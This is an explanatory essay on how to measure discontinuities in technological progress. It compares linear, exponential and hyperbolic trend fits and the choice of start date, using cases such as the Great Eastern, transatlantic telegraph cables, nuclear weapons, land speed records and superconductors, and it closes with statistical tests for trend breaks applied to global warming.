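Measuring a jump from the previous record can mislead when that record was far ahead of the trend. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was 692 feet long, and no ship was longer until the 705-foot *Oceanic* of 1899. The *Oceanic* looks like a small, late advance when compared only with the *Great Eastern*, because it added 13 feet in 41 years. It would probably look ordinary against a trend line fitted to the other ships of the period.

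The method also depends on the purpose of the calculation. *description vs simulated prediction*, a discussion post by a member of the AI Impacts team, distinguishes between describing how a metric changed and assessing how well people could have forecast it. To describe the change, the post recommends drawing the best line through the points and calculating how far the new record lies from it.

The post argues that a trend line can be a poor guide, and gives the transatlantic telegraph as an example. By AI Impacts' method, the second cable, in 1866, was nearly as big an advance over the first as the first had been over ships. But the first cable worked extremely badly, while the second worked about as well as a good telegraph cable of its day. A forecaster in 1860 would have done better to ask how long it would take to get a normal cable working.

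### Counting the years until someone beats the record

A third method doesn't use the prior rate. It counts the years the record stood, t2 − t1, where t2 is the year in which someone first exceeds y1. Sempere uses it for the length of the *Great Eastern*, which launched in 1858. The *Oceanic* exceeded that length in 1899, so he calls it a discontinuity of 41 years. According to AI Impacts, a ship exceeded the *Great Eastern*'s gross tonnage in 1901 and its capacity of 4,000 passengers in 1913, which gives 43 and 55 years for those metrics.

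These figures are about a tenth of AI Impacts' 416 years for the same ship. Part of the gap comes from the metrics, since the 416 years are for builder's old measurement and Sempere's figure is for length. The 416 years are also a forecast from ship sizes up to 1855, whereas the 41 years are based on what shipbuilders did after 1858.

The two would agree if the rest of the field continued at the prior rate as though the jump had never happened. In the illustration, other builders would continue from 600 at 2 units a year and reach 800 in year 150, which is 95 years after the new record. At the prior rate, shipbuilders would have matched the *Great Eastern*'s tonnage in 2274, but they exceeded it in 1901. Allowing for the different tonnage measures, the largest ships grew very roughly nine times as fast as the old trend implied.

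How long a record stands depends on what competitors do next, and the jump itself can influence them. The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 was a jump of 140 years in 1987. Researchers had a new family of materials to explore, and another compound beat its record that same year. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a jump of 2,085 years, and its record stood for eight years, until the second cable. Grace attributes most of that delay to lack of support for another attempt.

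A record can also stand for a long time without having been a large jump. The tallest Egyptian pyramid held the height record for nearly four thousand years, but it is not on AI Impacts' list of structures that were more than ten years ahead. It was the last of five record pyramids built in about a century, so height had been rising fast just before it. Its record lasted because people then stopped building such tall structures.

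A researcher can calculate the size of a jump in years on the day the record is set, because every number in the formula is already available. The number of years the record will last is known only once someone beats it. Until then, the time it has stood is only a minimum, which grows every year regardless of the size of the jump. In 1890, for example, the *Great Eastern*'s length record had stood for 32 years, and no one could have known how much longer it would last.

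## Choosing a linear, exponential or other trend

The linear and exponential formulas gave 95 and 74 years for the same three records, so a researcher has to choose the shape of the prior trend before calculating the size of a jump. Plotting the metric against the date gives a straight line if the trend is linear, and plotting the logarithm of the metric against the date gives one if the trend is exponential. But early records are often too few or too scattered to show which graph is straighter.

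Researchers at AI Impacts assume that a trend is linear or exponential unless the records very clearly follow some other curve, and they don't usually search for curves that fit better. The researchers tend to treat a trend as linear if the records don't bend upward, and lean toward exponential if the shape is ambiguous. They use their own judgment to choose the fit and reconsider it at each new record, because a series that looked linear for a century can start to look exponential.

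### How the shape changes the size

For a metric that rises, the exponential size is never larger than the linear one, provided that both use the same start date and the same records. For a metric that falls, the exponential size is never smaller. To see why, write T for the years from the start date to the last record, u for the last record divided by the first (y0 / ys), and v for the new record divided by the last (y1 / y0). The years of progress in the jump are then:

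linear: T × (v − 1) / (1 − 1/u)

exponential: T × ln v / ln u

The proof uses the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1 for any positive x, with equality only when x = 1. Substituting v for x gives ln v ≤ v − 1. Substituting 1/u for x gives ln(1/u) ≤ 1/u − 1, which is the same as ln u ≥ 1 − 1/u.

If the metric rises, all four quantities are positive. The exponential formula has the smaller numerator and the larger denominator, so it gives fewer years. If the metric falls, u and v are below 1 and all four quantities are negative. Then ln v is further from zero than v − 1, and ln u is closer to zero than 1 − 1/u, so the exponential formula gives more years. Both formulas subtract the same number of elapsed years, so the subtraction doesn't affect which result is larger.

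Linear and exponential trends give nearly the same jump size in years when the jump and the earlier progress are both small relative to the metric's value. The two sizes differ more when a record doubles or rises tenfold, which is when people are most likely to suspect a discontinuity.

In AI Impacts' list of ten large, clear jumps, the published sizes for the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern* and nuclear weapons assume exponential trends, while the other seven match a linear trend. Recalculating those seven on exponential trends, with the same start dates and records, gives much smaller sizes.

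| Event | Published size, linear trend | Size on an exponential trend |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 | about 200 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | 1,335 | 12 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | about 500 | 28 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | 101 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 (altitude of a shell) | 227 | 60 |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | 140 | 33 |
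| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | 132 | 54 |

Five of the seven jumps fall below the list's 100-year threshold, and the transatlantic flight barely stays above it. All seven are still larger than ten years.

This does not make the published sizes wrong. The highest known temperature of superconduction had been rising by about 0.4 kelvin a year for 75 years, without steadily accelerating, so a straight line describes it reasonably well. The exponential figure for the second telegraph cable also seems implausible. The first cable had raised the record speed of a short message to about 41 times its level at the start date, 17 years earlier. An exponential trend through those records implies another 41-fold rise in the next 17 years, which would take another advance as large as the first transatlantic cable. But the table does show that, for half of the ten events, the claim of "more than a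 century of progress" depends on using a linear trend.

### Inverting or squaring a metric

With an exponential trend, a jump is the same size in years whether a journey is measured by its time or its speed, as explained above. The same is true when any metric is replaced with a fixed power of itself. The logarithm of x to the power p is p times the logarithm of x, so p multiplies both the jump and the prior rate and cancels when one is divided by the other. Inverting a metric is the case p = −1, and squaring it is p = 2. For ships of identical proportions, volume grows as the cube of length, so an exponential trend gives the same size in years for both.

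Jump sizes measured against a linear trend do not have this stability. The next table uses the illustration's records of 500, 600 and 800 units, and in each row a different version of the metric is assumed to change by the same amount every year.

| What changes by a fixed amount each year | Size of the jump in years |
|---|---|
| The square of the metric | 122 |
| The metric (linear trend) | 95 |
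| The logarithm of the metric (exponential trend) | 74 |
| 1 divided by the metric | 57.5 |
| 1 divided by the cube of the metric | 35 |

An extension of the proof above shows that the sizes come in this order for any rising metric. The last two rows are hyperbolic trends. If 1 divided by the metric falls by a fixed amount every year, it eventually reaches zero, and the metric becomes infinite at that date. In the fourth row this happens 250 years after the record of 600.

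Exponential sizes have a different weakness because they depend on where the scale has its zero. Switching from kelvin to Celsius moves the zero by 273 degrees. This doesn't change a linear size, because the jump and the prior rate are both calculated from differences between temperatures. But it makes the exponential size impossible to calculate for early superconductors, whose Celsius temperatures are negative and so have no logarithm. An exponential trend therefore suits metrics on which zero means none of the thing measured, such as length, weight or time.

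### Travel times around the world

The record time for a trip around the world falls over time, so its jumps should be larger, in years of progress, when measured against an exponential trend than against a linear one. They are larger in all four cases that Nuño Sempere calculated for *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*.

| Year | Change in travel | Size, linear trend | Size, exponential trend |
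|---|---|---|---|
| 1586 | From the first two expeditions to their successors | 203 | 240 |
| 1870 | From expeditions to liners and trains | 740 | 1,986 |
| 1931 | From ships and trains to airplanes | 11 | 40.5 |
| 1961 | From airplanes to Yuri Gagarin's spacecraft | 1 | 27.5 |

The linear and exponential sizes for 1586 are close because that voyage cut the record by less than a quarter. In 1870 the record fell to less than a seventh of its old value, and the exponential size is well over twice the linear one. With a threshold of ten years, the choice of trend affects only whether the 1961 jump counts.

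The jump sizes from the exponential trend are better here, because the linear trend would have predicted negative times within a few years of Gagarin's flight. Sempere thinks the natural fit is something between an exponential and a hyperbola. He explains that the overall record kept accelerating because new kinds of vehicle kept taking over from old ones. Ships became faster and then gave way to airplanes, which became faster until a rocket overtook them. He adds that nobody could have predicted rockets by extrapolating the speed of ships.

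His data are good only from 1870 to 1961, so he is most confident about the airplane of 1931. The two large jumps at the top of the table depend on much thinner records. For 1586, the prior trend consists of two voyages, which a trend of any shape could fit.

### Nuclear weapons

An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT that would produce the same explosion as one kilogram of it. In Grace's rounded figures, relative effectiveness rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons then reached about 4,500.

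On a linear trend, a rise from 0.5 to 2 in a thousand years is a rate of 0.0015 units a year. The jump from 2 to 4,500 is 4,498 units, or about 3 million years of progress at that rate. On an exponential trend, the rise from 0.5 to 2 is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The jump is about 11.1 doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress. With the same data, the linear estimate is more than 500 times the exponential one.

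AI Impacts treats the trend as exponential and reports about seven thousand years. The difference from 5,600 comes from Grace's rounding. The unrounded series begins with gunpowder at 0.5 in the year 800 and ends with hexanitrobenzene at 1.85 in 1942, so it doubles every 605 years instead of every 500. AI Impacts adds that a linear trend, or an exponential one without gunpowder, would still give more than three thousand years. That greatly understates the linear result, which is about 3.8 million years on AI Impacts' own records.

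The linear size of a jump depends on whether progress is measured as a rising or a falling quantity. The weight of explosive needed to match one kilogram of TNT fell from 2 kilograms to 0.5 in a thousand years, and then to about 0.2 grams. On this measure, the prior rate is 0.0015 kilograms a year and the jump is just under 0.5 kilograms, so the linear size is 333 years, while the exponential size is still about 5,600 years. A bomb a million times as powerful would also have a linear size of 333 years, because the weight can't go below zero.

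The records from before 1945 don't show whether the trend was linear or exponential. Relative effectiveness had risen less than fourfold in eleven centuries, and over so small a range the two trends are close together. They diverge only when extrapolated, in this case over thousands of years. Nuclear weapons were a large discontinuity on either trend, but the figure of seven thousand years is no more certain than the assumption of exponential growth.

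### Warships and the *Great Eastern*

Ship size is the clearest case in AI Impacts' collection where using a trend that is neither linear nor exponential changes the conclusion. Battles in the age of sail were usually long exchanges of fire between two lines of ships. Larger ships carried more guns and were harder to sink, so navies had reason to keep building them bigger. AI Impacts took its data from a Wikipedia table of the Royal Navy's first-rate ships of the line, the largest class of warship, for 1637 to 1876. It measured the ships by tonnage, in builder's old measurement, and by displacement, the weight of the water a ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight.

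Measured against the usual linear and exponential trends, ship size has jumped many times. AI Impacts treated tonnage as linear until 1804 and exponential afterward, and found eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years. It treated displacement as linear until 1795 and found six. HMS *Warrior* of 1860, one of the first two armored, iron-hulled warships, was the largest jump in both series, at 77 years for tonnage and 59 for displacement.

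With a hyperbolic trend, neither series has a jump of more than ten years. AI Impacts noticed that 1 divided by the cube of the tonnage falls roughly in a straight line over time, reaching zero in about 1869, when the tonnage would be infinite. On this trend *Warrior* is still the largest jump, at nine years.

Some evidence besides the fit favors the hyperbola. The *Ville de Paris* of 1795, the *Hibernia* of 1804 and the *Queen* of 1839 are jumps of 31, 25 and 41 years when measured against the usual trend shapes. AI Impacts found no dramatically different technology in any of them, as one would expect if they were ordinary steps in a trend growing faster than an exponential. AI Impacts does not know why ship size grew this way.

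#### A limit on the size of any jump

A hyperbola also limits how large a jump can be. The trend passes every possible value by the date it reaches infinity, so no record can be further ahead of the trend than the years remaining until that date. A ship launched in 1860 could be at most nine years ahead of a trend that reaches infinity in 1869. From 1859 onward, the choice of curve rules out ten-year jumps, whatever the navy built. The absence of such jumps is therefore informative only for earlier ships. The *Queen* could have been more than thirty years ahead, but the same method puts it only about eight years ahead.

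The limit matters most for the *Great Eastern*. AI Impacts puts the ship 416 years ahead in tonnage and 407 in displacement, but on a hyperbola it was 11 and 13 years ahead. For tonnage, measured in thousands of tons, 1 divided by the cube of the record fell from 0.2836 in 1637 to 0.0175 in 1855, or 0.00122 a year. At that rate it would have reached zero, meaning infinite tonnage, in another 14.3 years. The *Great Eastern*, at 22,990 tons, brought it almost to zero, and subtracting the three years since the last record leaves 11. A ship ten times as large would also have been 11 years ahead, because the figure depends almost entirely on how close the curve was to infinity.

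#### Warships as a stand-in for all ships

AI Impacts measures the *Great Eastern*, a civilian ship, against the trend for Royal Navy warships, arguing that the jump relative to all ships must be at least roughly as large. The largest ship in the world can never be smaller than the largest ship in the Royal Navy, so the trend for all ships began at or above the navy's. Just before the *Great Eastern*, the two were nearly level. The largest ship in the world was then the steamship *Persia*, launched about three years earlier, and AI Impacts estimates that the gap between the largest ship and the largest ship of the line was around 4 percent. The trend for all ships therefore can't have risen much faster than the navy's.

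Adding the 4 percent to the navy's last displacement makes little difference, lowering the jump from 407 years to about 380. The reasoning would fail if someone had launched a much larger ship between the *Persia* and the *Great Eastern*, but AI Impacts knows of none. AI Impacts also considered whether the tonnage formula might exaggerate the jump, since steamships were longer for their width than sailing ships, but displacement avoids this problem and gives nearly the same result.

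#### Which curve fits the warships

There are more options than one exponential and one hyperbola, because a hyperbola can be fitted to the tonnage, its square or its cube. The table has values for five curves that pass through the same two records, 1,522 tons in 1637 and 3,853 tons in 1855. The second column gives each curve's value for 1795, when the largest ship was actually 2,351 tons.

| What changes by a fixed amount each year | Value for 1795, tons | Year the trend reaches infinity | Size of the *Great Eastern* in years |
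|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnage | 3,210 | never | 1,787 |
| Logarithm of tonnage | 2,980 | never | 416 |
| 1 / tonnage | 2,710 | 1997 | 115 |
| 1 / tonnage squared | 2,440 | 1895 | 36 |
| 1 / tonnage cubed | 2,230 | 1869 | 11 |

The exponential is more than a quarter too high for 1795. The last two curves are within about 5 percent, and they do equally well for the *Queen* in 1839. So the records from before the *Great Eastern* pointed to growth faster than exponential, and 416 years is probably too many. But those records barely help in choosing between the square and the cube, which give 36 and 11 years.

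Later ships did not follow either kind of curve. An exponential trend from 1855 implies a largest warship of about 4,200 tons in 1876, and the cubic hyperbola implies no limit. The navy's series ends with a ship of 8,946 tons, more than twice the exponential's figure. Grace is unsure what to make of someone building an absurdly large and unprofitable ship a decade before the trend went to infinity. She wonders whether its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, knew of the trend, or whether the forces behind it pushed shipbuilders toward sizes the world was not ready for.

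### Which shape to expect

When the records don't show which trend fits best, a researcher has to rely on which trends are common among technologies. AI Impacts considers exponential trends much more common than hyperbolic ones. The success of Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts is evidence for exponential improvement over periods of up to twenty years. But they estimated the rate from only the five latest yearly changes, so a slow acceleration over a century would hardly have affected the forecasts' accuracy.

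Longer series for information technology suggest such an acceleration. In 2006 Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee compiled record series, in the sense used here, for storage density, bandwidth and computing speed, and for each of these per dollar. They proposed that all six trends were approximately exponential, each with its own constant rate.

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) reanalyzed the data, which go back to the nineteenth century in five of the six cases. They fitted a family of curves with an adjustable shape parameter. A value of 1 gives a linear trend, 0 an exponential one, and negative values give hyperbolas, with −3 corresponding to the curve for warships. They estimated the parameter from the data, allowing for correlation between errors at neighboring dates. In all six cases it was below zero by a statistically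 significant margin, which means that doubling times had been getting shorter.

This is good evidence against a single exponential over a century or more of information technology, but weaker evidence for a hyperbola. Nagy and colleagues also fitted a trend made of two exponentials, with a faster rate after some break date, and it also beat the single exponential in all six cases. They compared it with the hyperbola using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes each additional adjustable parameter. The two-part curve scored better in five of the six cases, but by margins too small to be decisive. The competing curves lie close together over the period of the data but diverge widely afterward. The estimated dates at which the hyperbolas reach infinity were too uncertain to be meaningful.

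Under either alternative, if progress has been speeding up, a single exponential fitted to the whole series underestimates the current rate and so overstates the size of a jump. The error is likely to be small for a series of ten or twenty years but could be large for a century of computing speeds, where a jump size calculated from an exponential trend is best read as an upper estimate. Six closely related metrics from one industry are no reason to expect similar acceleration in bridges or explosives, though it has also happened with warships.

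### Choosing a curve after the fact

A researcher who can choose any curve after seeing a jump can nearly always make it disappear. For example, fitting the cubic hyperbola used for the warships to AI Impacts' explosives records for 800 and 1942 gives a trend that reaches infinity in 1965, which shrinks the nuclear weapons jump from seven thousand years to about twenty. The two records are consistent with this curve, which would make the atomic bomb a modest improvement on trend, but nobody in 1942 had a reason to expect infinitely powerful explosives by 1965.

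It is just as easy to make the opposite error by drawing a straight line through the same records, which gives the three million years for nuclear weapons and the 1,787 for the *Great Eastern*. Splitting a series into sections gives the analyst still more freedom. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson, who warned that one can tell "any choice of stories from the selection of segments". For that reason they let a statistical procedure choose the break date, but they still expected the two-part curve to forecast poorly, because a trend that has changed its rate once might do so again.

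AI Impacts refuses to look for better curves, which guards against such tailoring. However, trends that really accelerate will then produce jumps that are too large or too numerous, as the warships probably do. A researcher can depart from the usual shapes more safely by choosing the curve using records from before the jump, and by checking that it also roughly matches records it was not fitted to. The hyperbola for warships roughly matches such records up to 1855 but is far off by 1876.

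If two or more shapes pass, the researcher can calculate the size of the jump on each. AI Impacts did something similar for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program. It tested the program's error rate, the logarithm of that rate and its inverse, and found no jump of more than ten years on any of them. For the *Great Eastern*, the same approach gives 11 to 36 years on the curves that fit the warships well, and about 400 years on AI Impacts' default. The cubic curve cannot give more than 11 years, so that figure should not count as evidence that the ship was unremarkable.

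## Choosing where the prior trend starts

After choosing a linear or exponential trend, a researcher has to pick its start date, which sets the prior rate. Moving that date a few records earlier or later can make an ordinary advance count as a discontinuity.

### Why a slow prior trend makes a jump large

The years of progress in a jump are the jump divided by the prior rate, so halving the rate doubles the years. In the illustration, the jump of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at 2 units a year, 200 years at 1 unit a year, and 20,000 years at 0.01 units a year. The size of the jump is this figure minus the 5 years that elapsed, so halving the rate from 2 units a year to 1 slightly more than doubles the size, from 95 years to 195.

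Replacing r with its definition shows how the start date enters:

years of progress = (t0 − ts) × (y1 − y0) / (y0 − ys)

A jump's size in years is the length of the prior trend multiplied by the ratio of the jump to the total progress on that trend. In the illustration, it is 50 × 200 / 100, or 100 years. Suppose the record had stood at 500 units for a century before year 0. Starting the trend at the beginning of that century makes it 150 years long with the same 100 units of progress, so the jump equals 300 years instead of 100. A long flat period at the start of a series can therefore multiply the size in years of a much later jump.

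The tallest structures before the Egyptian pyramids are an extreme case. By Grace's account, the record took seven thousand years to go from 5 meters to 13, or about 1.1 millimeters a year. On a linear trend, one extra meter represents 875 years of progress, and the 62.5-meter Pyramid of Djoser represents about 43,000. On the exponential trend that AI Impacts used, the pyramid was still about 8,500 years ahead. Any structure clearly taller than 13 meters would have been a jump of centuries or more, unless it came long after the previous record.

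### When to begin a new trend

When AI Impacts reconsiders the prior trend at a new record, it may change the trend's start date as well as its shape. A few slow years can make an apparent acceleration look like noise around a flatter line. If a metric was nearly flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, the researchers might judge a 1992 record against linear progress since 1967 instead of exponential progress since 1900. These reassessments rarely change the trend. *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, for example, begins a new trend only once.

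When growth speeds up, the researchers generally start the new trend at the third point. After one discontinuity, they still expect progress at roughly the old pace, since one fast step may be a fluke. After two in a row, they accept that progress has sped up and measure the third record against the faster trend.

The rule for when to start a new trend affects how many discontinuities a period of fast progress can contain. If the researchers started a new trend after one fast step, a second fast step would usually look normal. If they never started a new one, a permanent acceleration could produce a long run of discontinuities, although the prior rate would rise a little with each one.

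AI Impacts does not give a corresponding rule for slowdowns, which matter at least as much. Starting a new trend at a slowdown lowers the prior rate, so the next jump counts as more years of progress.

### Land speed records

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* reports four jumps, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, which appear only when the series is divided into several linear trends. Dry Lakes Racers Australia's *Land Speed Records 1898-2002* dates each record to the day, so one can repeat the calculation. The table comes with a warning that it is a work in progress, and AI Impacts used a different list, from Wikipedia, so small differences are to be expected. Where the table has speeds over both a kilometer and a mile, the figures below use their average, as AI Impacts did.

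The series begins in December 1898 with an electric car at 39 mph and ends in October 1997 with the jet car ThrustSSC at 762 mph. Measured against a single linear trend from 1898, the largest jump came on 15 October 1964, when Craig Breedlove raised the record from 468.7 to 526.3 mph, two days after the previous record. The record had risen 429.5 mph over the preceding 65.8 years, or 6.5 mph a year, so the jump of 57.6 mph equals 8.8 years of progress. No jump reaches ten years on this trend.

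AI Impacts reports a rate of 1.8 mph a year before the second jet-propelled record holder, which ran on 5 October 1964, and 164 mph a year from then through 1965. A trend starting in August 1939 matches the first rate, and one starting on 5 October 1964 comes close to the second, so AI Impacts probably divided the series at those points.

| Stretch | Record at start and end, mph | Rate, mph per year |
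|---|---|---|
| December 1898 to August 1939 | 39 to 369 | 8.1 |
| August 1939 to 5 October 1964 | 369 to 414 | 1.8 |
| 5 October 1964 to November 1965 | 414 to 601 | 168 |
| November 1965 to October 1983 | 601 to 633 | 1.8 |

Researchers chose the stretches by judging where the rate changed. The boundaries are easy to see on a graph, since the record rose almost every year in the late 1930s and then only twice between August 1939 and October 1964. Starting the prior trend in August 1939 for the 1964 jumps and in November 1965 for the 1997 jumps gives sizes close to the published ones.

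| Date | Driver | Jump, mph | Prior rate, mph per year | Years since last record | Size in years | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 1964 | Art Arfons | 20.0 | 1.80 | under 0.1 | 11 | 12 |
| 13 October 1964 | Craig Breedlove | 34.5 | 2.60 | under 0.1 | 13 | 13 |
| 25 September 1997 | Andy Green | 80.4 | 1.83 | 14.0 | 30 | 25 |
| 15 October 1997 | Andy Green | 47.9 | 3.55 | under 0.1 | 13 | 13 |

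The mismatch of 30 and 25 years may come from different speeds in the two lists or from a slightly different start date.

Breedlove's larger jump of 15 October 1964 is missing from this table because of the rule for new trends. It followed two discontinuities in a row, so AI Impacts measured it against the new trend, on which the record had been rising by tens of miles per hour within days. At that rate, a jump of 57.6 mph is a small fraction of a year's progress. On the trend from August 1939, the same jump would have been about 14 years ahead.

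All four published jumps depend on the researchers' decision to start a new trend when progress slowed, in 1939 for the first two jumps and in 1965 for the last two. These starts are consistent with a mirror image of the third-point rule, since two slow steps in a row preceded each fast period. But the choice of start has a large effect on the jump measured for the first ThrustSSC record, set on 25 September 1997.

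| Start date | Prior rate, mph per year | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| December 1898 | 7.0 | −2.5 |
| August 1939 | 6.0 | −0.6 |
| 5 October 1964 | 11.5 | −7 |
| November 1965 | 1.8 | 30 |
| October 1970 | 0.55 | 133 |

The car came later than three of these trends predicted, and was a moderate discontinuity on a fourth and a large one on the fifth. The 133-year figure is the least credible, because its prior rate comes from two records only 7 mph apart. The car that set the 1970 record was 8 mph faster over the kilometer than over the mile, so the choice of distance alone could change the rate severalfold.

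Grace thinks it arguably makes sense to expect short trends to continue when they are as well defined as those in land speed, which is a reason to divide the series into separate trends. But she does not count any of the four jumps as a clear departure from an established trend, and she considers the changes in the rate of progress more basic.

### Jumps that follow one another

A jump raises the prior rate used to measure the next jump, so the next one is smaller in years, as with the record of 800 in the illustration. The size of this effect depends on how long the prior trend is and how much it had risen.

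| Pair of jumps | Size of the first, years | Size of the second, years | Size of the second at the rate before the first, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductors, 1986 and 1987 | 26 | 140 | about 190 |
| Transatlantic telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866 | 2,085 | 1,335 | about 165,000 |
| Pyramids of Djoser and Meidum | about 8,500 | about 1,070 | about 2,400 |

#### Superconductors

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* models the records as linear up to 1986, with a second linear trend starting that year. The first superconductor, in 1911, worked at about 4 kelvin, and by 1973 the record was 23.2 kelvin, a rise of 0.30 kelvin a year. In 1986 a ceramic called LaBaCuO4 reached 35 kelvin. At the prior rate, that gain would have taken about 39 years, but it took under 13, so the record was 26 years ahead of the trend.

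The 1986 record raised the average rate since 1911 to 0.41 kelvin per year. In 1987, YBa2Cu3O7 reached 93 kelvin, and its jump of 58 kelvin equals 141 years of progress at that rate, or 140 after subtracting the year that passed.

The trend could also reasonably start in 1941, because that year's record of 16 kelvin was itself a 14-year jump. The rate from 1941 to 1986 was 0.42 kelvin a year, almost the same as before, which makes the 1987 jump 136 years. Starting in 1973 gives a rate of 0.93 kelvin a year and a jump of 61 years. This start is harder to defend because it leaves only two records on the trend and treats the progress between them as steady, although it came in one step in 1986. Still, someone who believed that superconductor research had sped up since 1973 would call the 1987 jump moderate rather than large.

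Researchers generally follow the third-point rule, but not always. The next record, BiCaSrCu2O9, reached 105 kelvin soon after two discontinuities in a row, so the rule calls for measuring it against the new trend. That trend rose 58 kelvin in about a year, so another 12 kelvin is worth a few months of progress. But AI Impacts lists the record as a 10-year discontinuity, which matches the rate since 1911. Here, the choice of whether to apply the rule determines whether the record counts as a discontinuity.

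#### Telegraph cables

Before the first transatlantic cable, the speed of a short message had been rising by about 0.2 knots a year since 1841, as steamships improved. The cable raised the record from about 14 knots to 455, counting the time needed to send the message. This raised the average rate since 1841 to about 26 knots a year, more than a hundred times the old rate. Even at the new rate, the second cable was 1,335 years ahead of the trend.

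The second cable was so far ahead of the prior trend because that trend was short and consisted almost entirely of the first jump. Its gain was about 79 times all the progress made in the 17 years from 1841 to the first cable. Multiplying 79 by 17 and subtracting the eight years between the cables gives about the published size of the jump. The length of the trend, which depends on the start date, therefore directly multiplies the result.

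If the trend starts with Columbus's second voyage in 1493, the 1866 cable is about 28,000 years ahead of it. If the trend starts with the fastest steamship of 1856, the cable is about 150 years ahead. The cable is a large discontinuity on all three trends, but its size in years varies by a factor of almost 200.

#### Pyramids

The Meidum Pyramid, about 92 meters tall, came some forty years after the Pyramid of Djoser. AI Impacts puts both more than a thousand years ahead of the trend. Grace counts only Djoser's as a clear departure, because after such a jump it is hard to tell what the trend should be. She says a second jump can still be clear if it is large enough to fall outside every plausible continuation of the trend. This may be why she counts the second telegraph cable, which was 78 times as fast as the first, but not the Meidum Pyramid, which was about one and a half times as tall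 as Djoser's.

Three more record-breaking pyramids soon followed, and AI Impacts lists none of them as a discontinuity. That fits a new trend starting at Djoser, along which the record had just risen about 29 meters in forty years.

#### Several jumps or one

A researcher could also treat successive jumps as a single event. The land speed record rose from 408 mph in September 1963 to 540 on 27 October 1964, with five records in October alone. If the list included only the last of these, the jump would be about 80 years on the trend from 1939. The full list gives two discontinuities of 12 and 13 years, because each record raises the prior rate for the next one, from 1.8 to 2.6 to 4.0 mph a year, and the third-point rule then replaces the trend.

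The combined figure is more informative for someone asking how suddenly the world changed, since few people would care whether the gain came in one day or over three weeks. Reporting both the combined figure and the separate sizes avoids having to decide whether October 1964 was one event or five.

### Testing for a break

AI Impacts starts new trends by judgment, but statisticians have formal tests for whether a trend changed. The simplest is the Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. The analyst must know the date of the possible break in advance, for example because a new rule took effect then.

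The analyst fits one straight line to all the data, and then separate lines to the data before and after the date. Each line leaves residuals, the gaps between the observed values and the values on the line. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether they fit better by more than chance would explain. It compares the sums of the squared residuals:

F = [(S − S1 − S2) / 2] / [(S1 + S2) / (n − 4)]

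S is the sum for the single line, S1 and S2 are the sums for the two separate lines, and n is the number of data points. The 2 is the number of parameters the second line adds (a slope and a starting level), and the 4 is the total for both lines.

An analyst has eight yearly values, 10, 11, 13, 14, 16, 20, 23 and 27, and has reason, apart from the data, to expect a change after the fourth. A single line fitted to all eight rises by 2.4 a year and leaves a sum of squared residuals, S, of 12.6. Separate lines fitted to the first four and last four values rise by 1.4 and 3.6 a year, and each has an S of 0.2. F is therefore ((12.6 − 0.4) / 2) / (0.4 / 4), or about 61. With this many points and no break, F would exceed 6.9 only 5 percent of the time, so the test detects a change.

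The Bai–Perron method, which Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron introduced in 1998, finds breaks whose dates are unknown. The analyst sets a minimum length for each stretch of data, often 15 percent of the total. For a single break, the method tries every permitted date and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals. For two or more breaks, it finds the best combination of dates, storing the result for each possible stretch to avoid refitting the same line.

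Adding breaks always reduces the residuals, so the method also needs a rule for when to stop. It can begin with no breaks and test whether adding one improves the fit by more than chance would, then whether adding a second does, and so on until the improvement is too small. It can also calculate a range of plausible dates for each break.

#### Why searching for the date calls for a stricter test

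Testing a date because the line on a graph seems to bend there amounts to searching through all the dates, and random scatter nearly always makes some date look like a bend. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each date, twenty independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 64 percent of the time. Tests at neighboring dates share most of their data, so the actual chance is lower, but it is still well above 5 percent.

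When a search picks the break date, the test's threshold has to match the largest result that the search would find in data with no break. The ordinary Chow threshold is too low for this and produces false breaks, so the Bai–Perron tests use higher thresholds.

The same problem arises when a researcher divides a record series by eye, as with land speed, because they see the fast and slow stretches first and place the boundaries where the contrast is greatest. Starting a slow stretch at the last record of a fast one also leaves out all the fast progress. This makes the prior rate lower, and the next jump larger in years, than if the trend had started partway through the fast stretch.

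### Has global warming sped up?

*Is a Recent Surge in Global Warming Detectable?* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) tested a suggestion by some scientists and journalists that warming had accelerated around 2010. It used four annual series of average global surface temperature from 1850 to 2023, a much better data set than most record series.

Over the whole period, the main models detected one change in the warming rate in each record, between 1963 and 1973 depending on the record and the model, and none after that. In the HadCRUT record, the rate rose about sixfold, from 0.003 to 0.018 degrees Celsius a year.

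They then fitted two lines to the 54 yearly values from 1970 to 2023 in the same record. The lines had to meet at the break, and they tried every possible break date except those in the first and last 10 percent of the series. The evidence for a change in slope was strongest at 2012, with warming of 0.019 degrees a year before and 0.029 after, an increase of 53 percent.

The test statistic is the difference between the slopes divided by its standard error, the typical size of the error in estimating that difference. Here it is 1.53. If the researchers had known in advance that the change came in 2012, they would have needed about 2.01 for significance at the 5 percent level. Because they searched for the date, they needed 3.11. They found this threshold by simulating 100,000 series with one constant rate of warming and the same kind of yearly variation, and recording the largest statistic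 in each. Only 5 percent of these exceeded 3.11.

The 2012 change fails even the easier test, so the search for a date did not affect the result. It would have if the statistic had been 2.5, which is high enough for a date fixed by theory but too low for one picked from a graph.

A change in slope can be real and important for years before a test can detect it. Beaulieu and colleagues had only eleven years of data after the suspected break, so the warming rate would have had to double, to 0.039 degrees a year, for their test to detect a change. If the data continued to 2040, an increase of about 40 percent would be enough. They therefore do not conclude that warming kept a constant rate.

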